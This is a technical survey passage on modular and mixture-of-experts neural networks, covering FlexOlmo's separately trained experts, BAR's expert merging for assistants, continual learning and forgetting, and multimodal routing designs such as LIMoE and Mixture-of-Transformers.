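The joint training in Branch-Train-MiX requires all the data to be in one place, which rules out hospitals, publishers and other owners who cannot share theirs. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text. Each data owner then builds a mixture with two experts, both copied from the public model. The owner freezes one expert and the attention weights, and trains the other expert on private data. All the new experts therefore learn to work with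 the same public expert and attention weights.

The router also comes in separate parts, because its table has one row of numbers for each expert. Each owner starts a row from the average embedding (a list of numbers that summarises a text) of some private documents, then trains it together with the expert. Stacking the rows produces the complete router. Since each row has learned to compete only with the public expert's row, the method adds a negative constant bᵢ to each private expert's score. Expert i then beats the public expert only if

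rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_public · x

where rᵢ is the row for expert i and x is the token's internal representation.

Shi and colleagues tested the method with public text and three simulated private collections: mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 | 50.4 |
| FlexOlmo without coordinated training | 38.8 | 19.3 |
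| FlexOlmo | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| Mixture trained on all data, same compute | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Mixture trained on all data, twice the compute | 51.5 | 53.4 |

Without coordinated training, the mathematics expert lost most of its skill when it joined the others, although its training data was the same. Keeping the data separate reduced performance only slightly at equal compute, but the jointly trained mixture did clearly better once it had seen as much data as FlexOlmo. A brief optional stage that trained the router on public documents resembling the private ones raised FlexOlmo's average to 47.8.

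To withdraw an owner's data, an engineer deletes the owner's expert and its row in the router. No other weights need to change, because none of them learned from that data. This is a stronger guarantee than deleting an expert from an ordinary mixture, where every expert and all the attention weights may have learned from the same documents. The optional router training slightly weakens this guarantee, because a classifier trained on the private data chooses the public documents used in that training.

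Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from a larger model with seven private collections. The score for writing news articles fell, while scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The news expert had contributed only modestly to begin with. The public model alone scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the complete model.

Sharing a module can still reveal some of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether any of ten attempts reproduced the next part almost exactly. At least one attempt did so for 1.6 per cent of documents with the mathematics expert alone, 0.7 per cent with FlexOlmo and 0.1 per cent with a model that had never seen the documents. Deleting the expert from FlexOlmo does not remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

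### Adding skills to a finished assistant

FlexOlmo adds knowledge at an early stage of training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, April 2026) extended the idea to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to chat and follow instructions. Its method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), added experts for mathematics, code, tool use (writing correctly formatted calls to other software) and safety (refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones).

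As in FlexOlmo, each new expert trains separately, in a mixture with one frozen expert called the anchor. The anchor contains the assistant's original feed-forward networks. The new expert starts from the weights the base model had before it was trained as an assistant, so training does not have to undo the assistant's behavior.

Freezing all the shared weights, as FlexOlmo does, works badly at this stage. An assistant's training changes how it behaves as well as what it knows, and it may introduce new tokens, such as markers for a tool call. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the model at each stage:

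| Stage | Experts | Shared weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training on large collections of text | Mathematics, code | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | All four | Those that turn tokens into numbers and back |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks of answers | Mathematics, code | All, including attention |

With the token weights frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool-use training. Unfreezing these weights raised the score to 46.4. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, the model did not improve while the shared weights were frozen.

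BAR then combines the four experts and the anchor in one model. It averages the shared weights, because they now differ between the four training runs. Finally, it trains only the router, using 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data, with examples from every domain.

The experts lost very little from averaging, though it could have ruined the match between each expert and its inputs. The mathematics score went from 55.8 with the separate expert to 56.2 in the combined model, code from 50.4 to 49.9, tool use from 46.4 to 45.6, and safety from 94.6 to 94.0. One likely reason is that the attention weights changed only during reinforcement learning, which used a learning rate less than a hundredth of the fine-tuning rate.

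### Comparing BAR with retraining

Morrison and colleagues used 19 tests in seven categories and averaged the category scores. The table leaves out the knowledge and reasoning columns, where most methods differed little.

| Method | Overall | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
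| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 |
| Weight merging without mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 |
| Weight merging with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 |

BAR scored higher than retraining without mid-training, but this is not clear evidence for modules, because BAR's mathematics and code experts had mid-training. Retraining with mid-training is a closer comparison, and it scored 1.4 points higher than BAR overall. The retrained model's 9.7-point lead in code is enough to explain the whole difference.

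BAR also needs more computation to run than the retrained models, which are dense and use 7 billion parameters. Its five-expert model has about 24 billion, judging by the size of FlexOlmo's experts, which have the same design, and its score of 49.1 requires running all five experts on every token. With four experts active it scored 48.2, but with three it fell to 36.8, so conditional computation saves little here.

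Weight merging averages complete dense models, including their feed-forward networks. This can fail even in a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of −2 and −3, but averaging the two pairs gives 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs zero. Averaging works much better when the weights are close together. For example, averaging the pair 2 and 3 with the pair 2.2 and 2.8 gives 2.1 and 2.9, which multiply the input by 6.09. Morrison and colleagues suggest that mid-training moved the dense models too far apart to merge. BAR avoids most of this problem by keeping the feed-forward networks separate and averaging only the shared weights.

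### Replacing one expert

BAR's main advantage appears when an engineer wants to improve one skill. Morrison and colleagues replaced a code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, which raised the combined model's code score by 16.5 points, from 33.4 to 49.9. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the combined model's mathematics score by 13.0 points, from 43.2 to 56.2. The separate experts had improved by 20.7 points for code and 13.9 for mathematics, so most of each improvement carried over to the combined model. No other category lost more than half a point in either case.

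Adding experts one at a time worked nearly as well. The mathematics score was 57.9 when only the mathematics expert had been added and 56.2 after the other three were added.

After any of these changes, the engineer also has to average the shared weights again and retrain the router, but both steps take little compute. A dense model has to be retrained on the data for every domain each time one is added. If four domains require equal work and arrive one after another, retraining the dense model takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of compute and BAR takes about 4. The saving disappears if all four arrive together, since retraining then also takes 4. It also disappears if the original assistant is upgraded, because every expert has to be trained again to work with the new anchor.

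BAR also lacks FlexOlmo's guarantee about withdrawn data. The averaged shared weights contain changes from every expert's training, so deleting an expert leaves traces of its data in the attention and token weights. To remove those traces, an engineer would have to average the shared weights again without that expert and retrain the router.

### What a module carries besides its label

The chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, although the paper's abstract claims "no degradation to existing domains". Scores fell from 77.8 to 66.0 for strict instruction-following and from 20.0 to 11.4 for open-ended conversation. Both kinds of retraining also lowered the chat score, but by only 5 to 6 points.

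The anchor still has the original skill because its weights never changed. Restoring the original shared weights and always routing to the anchor would reproduce the original assistant, so the loss must come from the other experts' contributions, the averaged shared weights, or both. Sending chat questions only through the anchor while keeping the averaged weights would help separate these causes. If the score recovered, better routing could solve the problem.

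Modules can also bring benefits that their names do not mention. Adding only the mathematics expert raised the assistant's safety score from 51.3 to 72.7 after fine-tuning and to 75.4 after reinforcement learning. The code and tool-use experts had similar effects. Mathematics itself is an unlikely cause, because Morrison and colleagues mixed general conversations and instructions into the fine-tuning data for every expert. They also trained versions without this general data:

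| Expert after fine-tuning | Safety, own data only | Safety, with general data | Chat, own data only | Chat, with general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 72.7 | 15.7 | 40.9 |
| Code | 65.4 | 77.3 | 26.4 | 40.1 |
| Tool use | 73.2 | 79.1 | 21.9 | 39.3 |

Training on mathematics data alone lowered the safety score below the original 51.3, so the general data accounts for the mathematics expert's gain. The general data accounts for less of the other two experts' gains. Training on tool-use data alone raised the score to 73.2, perhaps because the data contains examples of declining a request, or because an expert that gets worse at conversation also gets worse at carrying out harmful instructions.

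It is also unclear why the general data helped so much, since the original assistant had already been trained on it. The assistant's later reinforcement learning for following precise instructions may have weakened its refusals, and training the new experts on the general data could have restored them. Measuring the assistant's safety before and after the reinforcement learning would test this explanation.

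The general data probably also helps the experts work together. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, merged a mathematics model with a code model by averaging all their weights in various proportions. When each model had trained only on its own subject, accuracy on mathematics fell from about 85 per cent to below 50 as the code model's share rose. When each had trained on 70 per cent of its own subject and 30 per cent of the other, the merged model stayed strong in both across a wide range of proportions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models' weights staying closer together. BAR averages only the shared weights, so the effect may be smaller in BAR.

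General data makes the experts easier to combine but less distinct, because they all learn some of the same skills. Before the safety expert was added to BAR, the model with the other three new experts already scored 74.9 on safety. The safety expert therefore added only about 19 points of BAR's 43-point safety gain over the original assistant, and removing it would probably leave much of that gain.

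## Learning new tasks without losing old ones

Training a network on a new task can ruin its performance on an old one, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) traces the classic explanation to McCloskey and Cohen, who wrote in 1989 that updates for the new task overwrite weights needed for the old task.

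A network with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), and training finds the weights 1 and 1. Task B requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 0). With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is the error times the input:

(1 − 3) × (1, 0) = (−2, 0)

Training on task B therefore raises w₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The output for task A is now 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but the gradient for task B contains no information about task A. Replay supplies that information by mixing old examples into the new training data. It takes extra computation, though, and the old data may no longer be available.

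Modules offer another solution. An engineer can freeze the old weights and give task B a new module with its own two weights, so the old module still outputs 2 for task A. This leaves three problems:

- The model grows with every task.
- Layers that all the modules share can still change, unless the engineer freezes them too.
- The network has to send each input to the right module. In the example, the new module would output 3 for task A's input. A router trained only on recent data can forget where old inputs should go, even when the modules for them are intact.

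### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task a complete network, called a column, and froze it after training. Each layer of a new column also receives features from the frozen columns:

hₖ = ReLU(Wₖgₖ + Σ Uₖⱼgⱼ)

Here hₖ is the output of a layer in column k, gₖ is the output of the layer before it, and the sum runs over all earlier columns j. Training adjusts only Wₖ and the connections Uₖⱼ. Since these connections run only from old columns to new ones, a new task cannot affect an old one. Ten tasks need ten columns and 45 links between columns at each layer.

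"Progressive Neural Networks" tested the design on video games. Its transfer score compares a network's average performance during training with that of a network trained only on the new game, which scores 100. On altered versions of Pong, two-column networks averaged 209, while fine-tuning a whole network from the old game averaged 181. On Atari games the averages were 132 and 133, so the columns helped with the new game no more than fine-tuning did, though they preserved the old skill. On 3D mazes the averages were 491 and 235, but the medians were only 115 and 112, so a few very large gains account for most of the difference.

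A progressive network needs a label identifying the task, because it has no mechanism for choosing which column to use. Rusu and colleagues found that new columns used only a fraction of their capacity and that this fraction shrank as the number of columns grew.

Links to unrelated tasks can also hurt performance. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) describes the features of irrelevant columns as noise that can make a new column worse than one trained alone. Its design gives each earlier column a learned gate between 0 and 1 and replaces each full weight matrix with two thin ones. For a layer of 512 neurons and a rank of 8, this reduces a link from 262,144 weights to 8,192.

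### Searching for modules to reuse

Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, limited growth by letting tasks share modules. Each of their image classifiers is a chain of seven modules from a common library. When a new task arrives, the method works as follows:

1. Run the new images through every old classifier and test how well its final features group images of the same class. Pick the classifier whose features work best.
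2. Build seven candidate networks. The candidates keep different numbers of the old classifier's early modules and use new modules after them.
3. Train the new modules in each candidate, with the old ones frozen.
4. Keep the candidate that does best on validation data, and add its new modules to the library.

Without the first two steps, a library with 100 modules for each of the seven positions would allow 10¹⁴ combinations. The table shows averages over five short sequences of image tasks.

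| Method | Accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One network, fine-tuned on each task | 19% | 2.4 MB |
| A separate network for each task | 58% | 14.1 MB |
| Progressive networks | 57% | 48.2 MB |
| Module search | 64% | 11.6 MB |

The search took about five times as much computation as training separate networks. On a sequence of 100 tasks, the method was 18 percentage points more accurate than separate networks and used less than half the memory. On two standard benchmarks with ten tasks each, however, it shared no modules because the tasks were distinct and had plenty of data, so those benchmarks are of little use for studying reuse, though they can measure forgetting.

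The search fails when the early modules need to change. In one sequence, a handwritten-digit task returned with a different background colour. A network that learned a new first layer for each task gained about 40 points over training from scratch, while the module search gained nothing because it could not replace the first module and keep the rest.

Like progressive networks, the method needs the task's number both in training and in use. Freezing also prevents later tasks from improving earlier ones.

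### Experts without task labels

Hihn and Braun (2022), in *Hierarchically Structured Task-Agnostic Continual Learning*, wanted a network that could work out for itself which modules an input needs. Each layer has several experts, and a router picks one of them for each input. Nothing is frozen. Instead, training maximises

performance − β₁ · (change in the router's choices) − β₂ · (change in the experts' weights)

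where β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Each weight is a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and the penalties use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a weight's mean moves from μ₀ to μ₁ and its spread σ stays the same, the divergence is (μ₁ − μ₀)²/2σ². Moving a weight by 0.3 costs 4.5 if its spread is 0.1, but only 0.045 if its spread is 1. The penalty therefore protects weights that earlier tasks fixed precisely and leaves the others free to change.

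The network does not need a task label when it is used. Training still requires knowing when a new task begins, because the current distributions then become the new reference point.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one task after another | 17.3% | 66.6% | 19.8% |
| Hihn and Braun's experts | 97.1% | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| The same with generated old images | 97.5% | 81.0% | 37.2% |
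| Ordinary network, retrained on all tasks | 97.6% | 80.4% | 52.3% |

The method almost matched full retraining on permuted MNIST and CIFAR-10 but fell far short on CIFAR-100. Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels of the digits differently for each task. Each CIFAR-10 task was a choice between two classes, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, while each CIFAR-100 task had ten classes.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of having experts from that of the penalties. Better evidence that experts help comes from a test in which one network learned to control five simulated bodies in turn. Among networks with one, two and four experts, those with more experts forgot less. Two rival methods learned the individual tasks better, but forgot each one when the next began.

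### When a router has to stop learning

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, calculated how much a mixture of experts forgets in a simplified setting. They made four main assumptions:

- In each round, one of N tasks arrives at random from a fixed pool, so tasks recur.
- Each task is to learn a linear function from fewer examples than the function has weights.
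- The data for each task contain a signal that identifies it.
- A linear router sends all of a task's data to one of M experts, which changes its weights as little as it can while fitting the new examples exactly.

An expert's error on a task is the squared distance between its weights and the task's true weights. Forgetting after round t, written Fₜ, is the average increase in this error since each earlier round. With a single expert, forgetting grows with the differences between the tasks. With several experts, the upper bound on forgetting has the same form, but only tasks sent to the same expert interfere with one another.

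If there are enough experts (roughly N ln N), each settles on one task after T₁ rounds of exploration. The expected forgetting from then on is

E[Fₜ] = E[F at round T₁] · (T₁ − 1)/(t − 1)

If exploration takes 200 rounds, average forgetting after 2,000 rounds is about a tenth of what it was at the end of exploration. The total, (t − 1) · E[Fₜ], stays the same, because later rounds neither add to the forgetting from exploration nor undo it. Extra experts do not help, because the length of exploration, T₁, is proportional to the number of experts, M. With fewer experts than tasks, each expert handles a group of similar tasks, and a little forgetting remains.

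The most surprising claim is that the router must eventually stop learning. It is trained with a load-balancing loss and a penalty for choosing an expert that has to change a lot. Once the experts have settled, only the load-balancing loss still affects the router, and further training brings all the experts' scores closer together. The router also adds a little random noise to the scores. Suppose σ₀, which limits how much the tasks differ, is 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, the scores of suitable and unsuitable experts differ by about 0.03 at first, while the noise is about 0.003. After ten times as many rounds, the difference is at most about 0.0003, so the noise decides which expert gets the task.

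In simulations with six tasks, forgetting fell almost to zero when the router stopped learning and fluctuated widely when it did not. Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 images behaved similarly. Stopping is safe in this setting because every task appears during exploration, but a real system may later be given a kind of task that its frozen router never learned to recognise. A router trained with a different loss might not need to stop learning.

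### How adding experts misdirects old inputs

Even if an engineer freezes every old weight, a new expert can take inputs away from an old one. Suppose a router gives an image from an old task scores of 2 for expert 1 and 1 for expert 2, so expert 1 handles it. The engineer adds expert 3 and trains its row of the router only on images from the new task. That training doesn't teach the row to give old images low scores. If it gives this one 2.5, the image goes to expert 3, although expert 1 and its score have not changed.

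*Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) calls this routing drift and counters it by preserving the router's earlier behaviour on old classes. Another solution is to keep a separate router for each task. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested this on 100 image tasks and found that performance dropped sharply when a single, growing router replaced the separate ones. But separate routers require another component to choose between them.

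### Continued training of language models

The methods above were developed on games and small images, usually with clear boundaries between tasks. Language models learn from huge collections of text that overlap in content, and engineers often continue training a finished model on a new language or subject. Dense models forget during this further training. In *Group then Scale* (2025), a dense model learned four new languages, including Malayalam and Serbian, and its perplexity rose by 2.0 on the languages with little or moderate training data among its original 18.

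In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) compared a dense model of 570 million parameters with mixture-of-experts models that used about as much computation per token but had 2 billion parameters in total. They trained each model on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then on 200 billion tokens of either mostly German text or mostly code. Replayed English made up 40 per cent of the German stage and 30 per cent of the code stage. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on all the data together, which took three times as many tokens as the second stage.

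The table shows the results for the dense model and the best mixture, which had 31 small experts and used three per token, plus one that always ran. Forgetting is the rise in loss on English text. The last two columns show the average of the losses on English and on the new data.

| New data | Model | Forgetting | Loss, continued training | Loss, full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Dense | 0.066 | 2.157 | 2.164 |
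| German | Mixture | 0.037 | 1.895 | 1.895 |
| Code | Dense | 0.059 | 1.982 | 1.958 |
| Code | Mixture | 0.046 | 1.811 | 1.782 |

Continued training nearly matched full retraining for both the mixture-of-experts model and the dense model. The mixture-of-experts model forgot less, which Thérien and colleagues attribute to its larger number of parameters, so the difference is not evidence that routing protects old knowledge.

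Replay mattered far more than the design of the model. Without it, the mixture's English loss rose by 1.055 after training on German, nearly tripling its perplexity. With 40 per cent replay, perplexity rose by about 4 per cent. The paper's claim that mixtures are robust even without replay applies mainly to load balance, which recovered within 500 training steps.

The mixture's advantage also disappears when forgetting is measured by accuracy on ten English tests. The mixture's average accuracy fell by 2.0 points after the German stage and 1.9 after the code stage, while the dense model's fell by 1.7 and 0.6. The mixture had more accuracy to lose, however, and it still scored higher overall.

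In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (October 2026), Chu, Pai and Ma compared models with similar losses instead of similar computation. Their mixture had 500 million active parameters and 2.4 billion in total, and the dense model had 1.1 billion. They froze the mixture's routers and trained both models on half a billion tokens of books, mathematics, code or German. The models learned the new material about equally well, but the dense model forgot 21 per cent more on average. Replacing a quarter of the new data with old data cut forgetting by about 70 per cent in both models, though the dense model still forgot 13 per cent more than the mixture. Each result comes from a single run, and the mixture again had more parameters in total.

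### Where language models forget

Changes to the attention weights could easily cause forgetting, since every token uses them whichever experts it goes to. In *MoE-CT* (2024), training the attention layers of a model with about 1.8 billion parameters severely damaged its original abilities. Training only the experts and the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, gave a better balance between old and new abilities.

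Chu and colleagues designed NESTOR to route attention as well, sending each token to several columns, each with its own attention weights and experts. In a simplified mathematical model, this prevents training on one kind of data from harming performance on others. The real NESTOR forgot only 3 per cent less than the ordinary mixture of experts. All tokens still share some experts and the weights at the model's input and output, and the last layers use every column for every token.

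Freezing a language model's router does not keep its choice of experts constant, because training can still change the representations the router receives. Thérien and colleagues let the routers keep learning and found that expert choices changed most in the early layers. The model trained without replay forgot the most, and its choices matched the original ones 10 to 15 percentage points less often than those of the model trained with replay.

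Continued training may not give new material its own experts. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) examined a Qwen model after further training on text enriched with Hebrew. Only 22 of its 128 experts were specific to Hebrew and 19 to English, while the other 87 served both languages. The model had fewer language-specific experts than before the training.

Several recent methods restrict both the router and the experts. *LEGO* adds experts to a language model, steers tokens from the new subject towards them, and limits changes to the old experts. *PASs-MoE* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that training both parts freely in models that process images and text causes the router's assignments to shift along with the experts, which blurs the original division of labour. *SAME* (2026) also traces forgetting to changes in both the router and the experts, and freezes selected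 experts during each task.

Strict separation prevents what a model learns on one task from helping it with another. In *CP-MoE*, Liu and Nguyen (2026) try to avoid this by training a temporary expert on each new task, then using it to guide changes to the permanent ones. Even with separate experts, as in the BAR model described earlier, an engineer has to retrain the router on examples from every domain.

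Growth is easier to manage when the new modules are small. The system in *On Token’s Dilemma* (2026) adds 16 tiny adapters to a vision-language model for each new task and freezes everything else. After ten tasks it has 160 adapters, but the router still picks only 16 at a time.

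## Modules for images, sound and text

When a network handles several kinds of data, an engineer can assign modules to each kind in advance, or a router can learn the assignment. Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017), in *One Model To Learn Them All*, used both methods in a single network for eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite this work for the hope that one mixture could combine experts built in different ways.

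In Kaiser's network, an image first passes through a stack of layers that look for local patterns, while a word only needs a lookup table. Both come out as lists of numbers of the same length and enter a shared body, where two mixture layers each pick four of 240 experts, whatever the kind of data. Because these experts all have the same design, only the input and output networks are built differently for different kinds of data.

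| Task | Accuracy, trained alone | Accuracy, trained on all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 67% | 66% |
| English to German | 71% | 72% |
| Speech recognition | 23% | 41% |
| Parsing sentences | 97% | 98% |

Joint training helped most where data were scarce. Adding only photographs to the parsing data raised the share of entirely correct parses from 11.7 to 12.7 per cent, and adding all the other tasks raised it to 14.5. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that such different tasks share some basic computations. A one-point gain with no measure of variation between runs is weak evidence for that. The larger gain may partly reflect network size, since the network trained on all eight tasks had four times as many experts as those trained on one. The paper does not report which experts handled which data, so it is unclear whether the router separated them.

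### Letting the router decide

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, examined that question in a network that matches images with captions. In the version they used for most tests, an image patch and a word take the following route:

1. The network cuts the image into 196 patches and the caption into up to 16 tokens.
2. One table of weights turns each patch into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each word. After this step, nothing tells the network which is which.
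3. In each mixture layer, the same router scores 32 experts for every patch and word, and sends each to the expert with the highest score.
4. The network averages the final lists for the patches and, separately, those for the words. Training makes the two averages similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for others.

With the usual load-balancing losses, the words tended to go to a single expert. Each expert could process only a fixed number of tokens, and the rest went unprocessed. An even share of the 212 tokens in a pair is about seven per expert, so if all 16 words are sent to the same expert, nine of them may go unprocessed. Because patches far outnumber words, this barely raises the balancing loss, which can be within 0.5 per cent of its minimum even when no words are processed.

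Mustafa and colleagues solved this by applying the two entropies described earlier to each kind of data separately. One loss lowers the per-sample entropy Hₛ for words, so that the router chooses decisively. By itself, it sent all the words to a single expert. The other loss raises the utilisation entropy Hᵤ, but only up to a limit:

max(0, log S − Hᵤ)

This is zero once the words are spread over the equivalent of S experts. Setting S to 9, for example, prevents collapse without requiring them to be spread over all 32.

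In one comparison, the entropy losses raised accuracy in classifying photographs from 17.5 to 57.2 per cent. They also raised it from 26.8 to 40.7 per cent when images and captions had 16 tokens each, so the larger number of image patches was not the only cause of the problem. The best combination of losses without the first entropy loss still reached 53.3 per cent, so the router can also work reasonably well with other losses.

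The next table compares LIMoE with dense networks and with a version that reserves five experts for words and 27 for image patches. Each network classifies a photograph by picking the class whose name best matches it, without training on labelled examples for that test.

| Model | Photographs classified correctly | Right image found for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| One dense network for both | 49.8% | 23.7% |
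| Separate dense networks | 54.7% | 26.6% |
| LIMoE, shared experts | 56.9% | 25.6% |
| LIMoE, reserved experts | 56.8% | 25.1% |

LIMoE clearly beat a dense network that used the same amount of computation. The separate dense networks, which used twice as much, were about as good as LIMoE at finding images. Reserving experts for each kind of data made almost no difference to accuracy, but it made training more stable and removed the need for entropy losses. Mustafa and colleagues still preferred a shared pool because dividing experts by hand gets harder with many kinds of data and tasks.

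Separate experts for images and text emerged in the largest LIMoE, which had 5.6 billion parameters. Only three or four of the 32 experts in a layer handled text, and some of the others concentrated on image patches showing hands, eyes, food or doors. This division was partly imposed, since the researchers had set a minimum of about four experts for text. In two smaller models with eight experts per layer, most experts handled both image patches and words.

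### Assigning weights in advance

*Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) goes further and gives each type of data its own attention weights as well as its own feed-forward networks. The model receives an image as 1,024 tokens, with text before or after it. It needs no router because every token is labelled with its data type.

A patch and a word still exchange information through attention. In a transformer, attention compares a query from one token with a key from another. If x is the word's list of numbers and z is the patch's, the strength of the connection from the word to the patch depends on

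(Q_text x) · (K_image z) / √d

where Q_text is the table of weights that makes queries for text, K_image makes keys for images, and d is the length of both. The word then collects information from the patches and other words with the strongest connections, and goes through the feed-forward network for text. The patch goes through the one for images.

Each token uses as many weights as in a dense model, so the computation per token is the same. With 7 billion active parameters, the separated model matched the dense model's final loss on text and images with 55.8 per cent of the training computation. When Liang and colleagues added speech, the separated model matched the dense model on speech with 37.2 per cent of the computation. In elapsed training time, it took 47.2 per cent as long as the dense model to reach the same performance on images and 75.6 per cent as long on text.

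The benefit for text almost disappeared when the model learned to produce images by diffusion, which gradually removes noise, instead of by predicting image tokens one after another. Images still needed only about a third of the computation. Liang and colleagues suggest that using different training objectives for text and images may already have reduced the conflict between them.

Liang and colleagues also let two of the three kinds of data share weights in a smaller model. When text and images shared weights, both lost the benefit of separation. When images and speech shared weights, speech got worse but images kept most of their gains. Sharing also leaves the model with fewer weights, which could explain part of the loss. However, an ordinary mixture with four experts per layer stored more weights than the separated model and did worse on images and speech. Its router let each expert pick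 its tokens, partly by looking at later text. Liang and colleagues note that this could distort the mixture's results in either direction.

These results are compatible with those of Kaiser and colleagues. Adding photographs can help a network parse sentences compared with training on sentences alone, even if separate weights are the better way to train on both. Separate weights need more memory, because three kinds of data require about three times as many weights in the transformer layers, and the image weights are unused when a user sends only text. Each part of a model divided by kind of data can also have its own router. When Liang and colleagues gave the text half of their model four experts, performance on text improved further and performance on images did not get worse.

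### Reserved experts in large models

The Chinese company Baidu used reserved experts in its 2025 ERNIE 4.5 models. The model card *ERNIE 4.5 VL 28B A3B* describes "modality-isolated routing" and two additional losses, which are meant to keep text and images from hindering each other's learning. The card for a much larger model, *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base*, describes the same design.

A year later, Baidu abandoned the separation. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), ERNIE 5.0 sends text, images, video and audio to one pool of experts and uses less than 3 per cent of its parameters on each token. Baidu expected shared experts to transfer knowledge between the four kinds of data, and wanted to avoid deciding by hand how many experts to give each kind.

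Some specialisation by kind of data emerged anyway. Some experts were used heavily for all four kinds, while others were used mostly for one. The experts used most for text overlapped more with those used most for images and video in deeper layers, where representations probably depend more on meaning than on format. Image and video understanding shared many experts, but image understanding and image generation used largely different ones. Calling one of these an "image expert" would therefore leave out the task, which is an important part of what determines when it is used. These counts show how ERNIE 5.0 divides its data among experts, but not whether sharing experts across kinds of data made the model better than giving each kind its own would have.

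Even when a router clearly divides cases among experts, the division may have little effect on the answers. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, trained small networks to recognise four emotions from words, speech and recorded movements. The networks blended the three sources before the router chose among seven experts. In one run, two experts received 99.1 per cent of the test cases. Exchanging information between the sources before blending them raised the average number of experts in use per case from 1.88 to 3.25, and in a run they examined closely, different emotions went to different experts. Accuracy barely changed, from 66.5 to 67.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of −4.7 to 7.3 points.

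Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the experts had not learned complementary functions. But six runs of each network are too few to rule out a gain of several points. Their main measure is also based on per-sample entropy, which cannot reveal module collapse by itself.

### Experts named for how they combine sources

Modules can also divide the work by how the sources relate to one another. I²MoE, a design from 2025, has an expert for each source's unique information, one for information the sources share and one for information that emerges only when they are combined. A router weights the experts' answers. For example, if a network has to guess a film's genre from its poster and a plot summary, both may show that the film is set in space (shared), only the summary may reveal a murder (unique), or a cheerful poster may suggest a satire only when paired with a grim plot (combined).

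Training encourages these roles by replacing one source at a time with random noise. The poster expert's output should change when noise replaces the poster but not when it replaces the summary. The shared-information expert's output should stay the same in both cases, and the combination expert's output should change in both.

In June 2026, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether such roles make explanations more faithful. An explanation here is a ranking of the parts of the input by their importance to the answer. They used film genres, screens from phone apps, and hospital records, and measured two things:

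- Comprehensiveness is how much the score for the predicted answer falls when the researchers blank out the parts ranked highest. A larger fall is better.
- Sufficiency is how much the score falls when they keep only those parts. A smaller fall is better.

They repeated both tests with the top 5 to 25 per cent of the input and compared the results with those for randomly chosen parts. In the table, larger gaps from the random results mean more faithful explanations. The penalty in the last two rows makes the experts' internal representations less similar.

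| Version, tested on app screens | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| No roles | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Roles | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Penalty on similarity | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Roles and penalty | 29.1 | 16.2 |

Roles alone made explanations slightly less faithful than those from a mixture without roles. Adding the penalty to the roles improved both measures on all three datasets, and predictions stayed about as accurate. On hospital records, for example, the comprehensiveness gap rose from 3.3 to 8.8.

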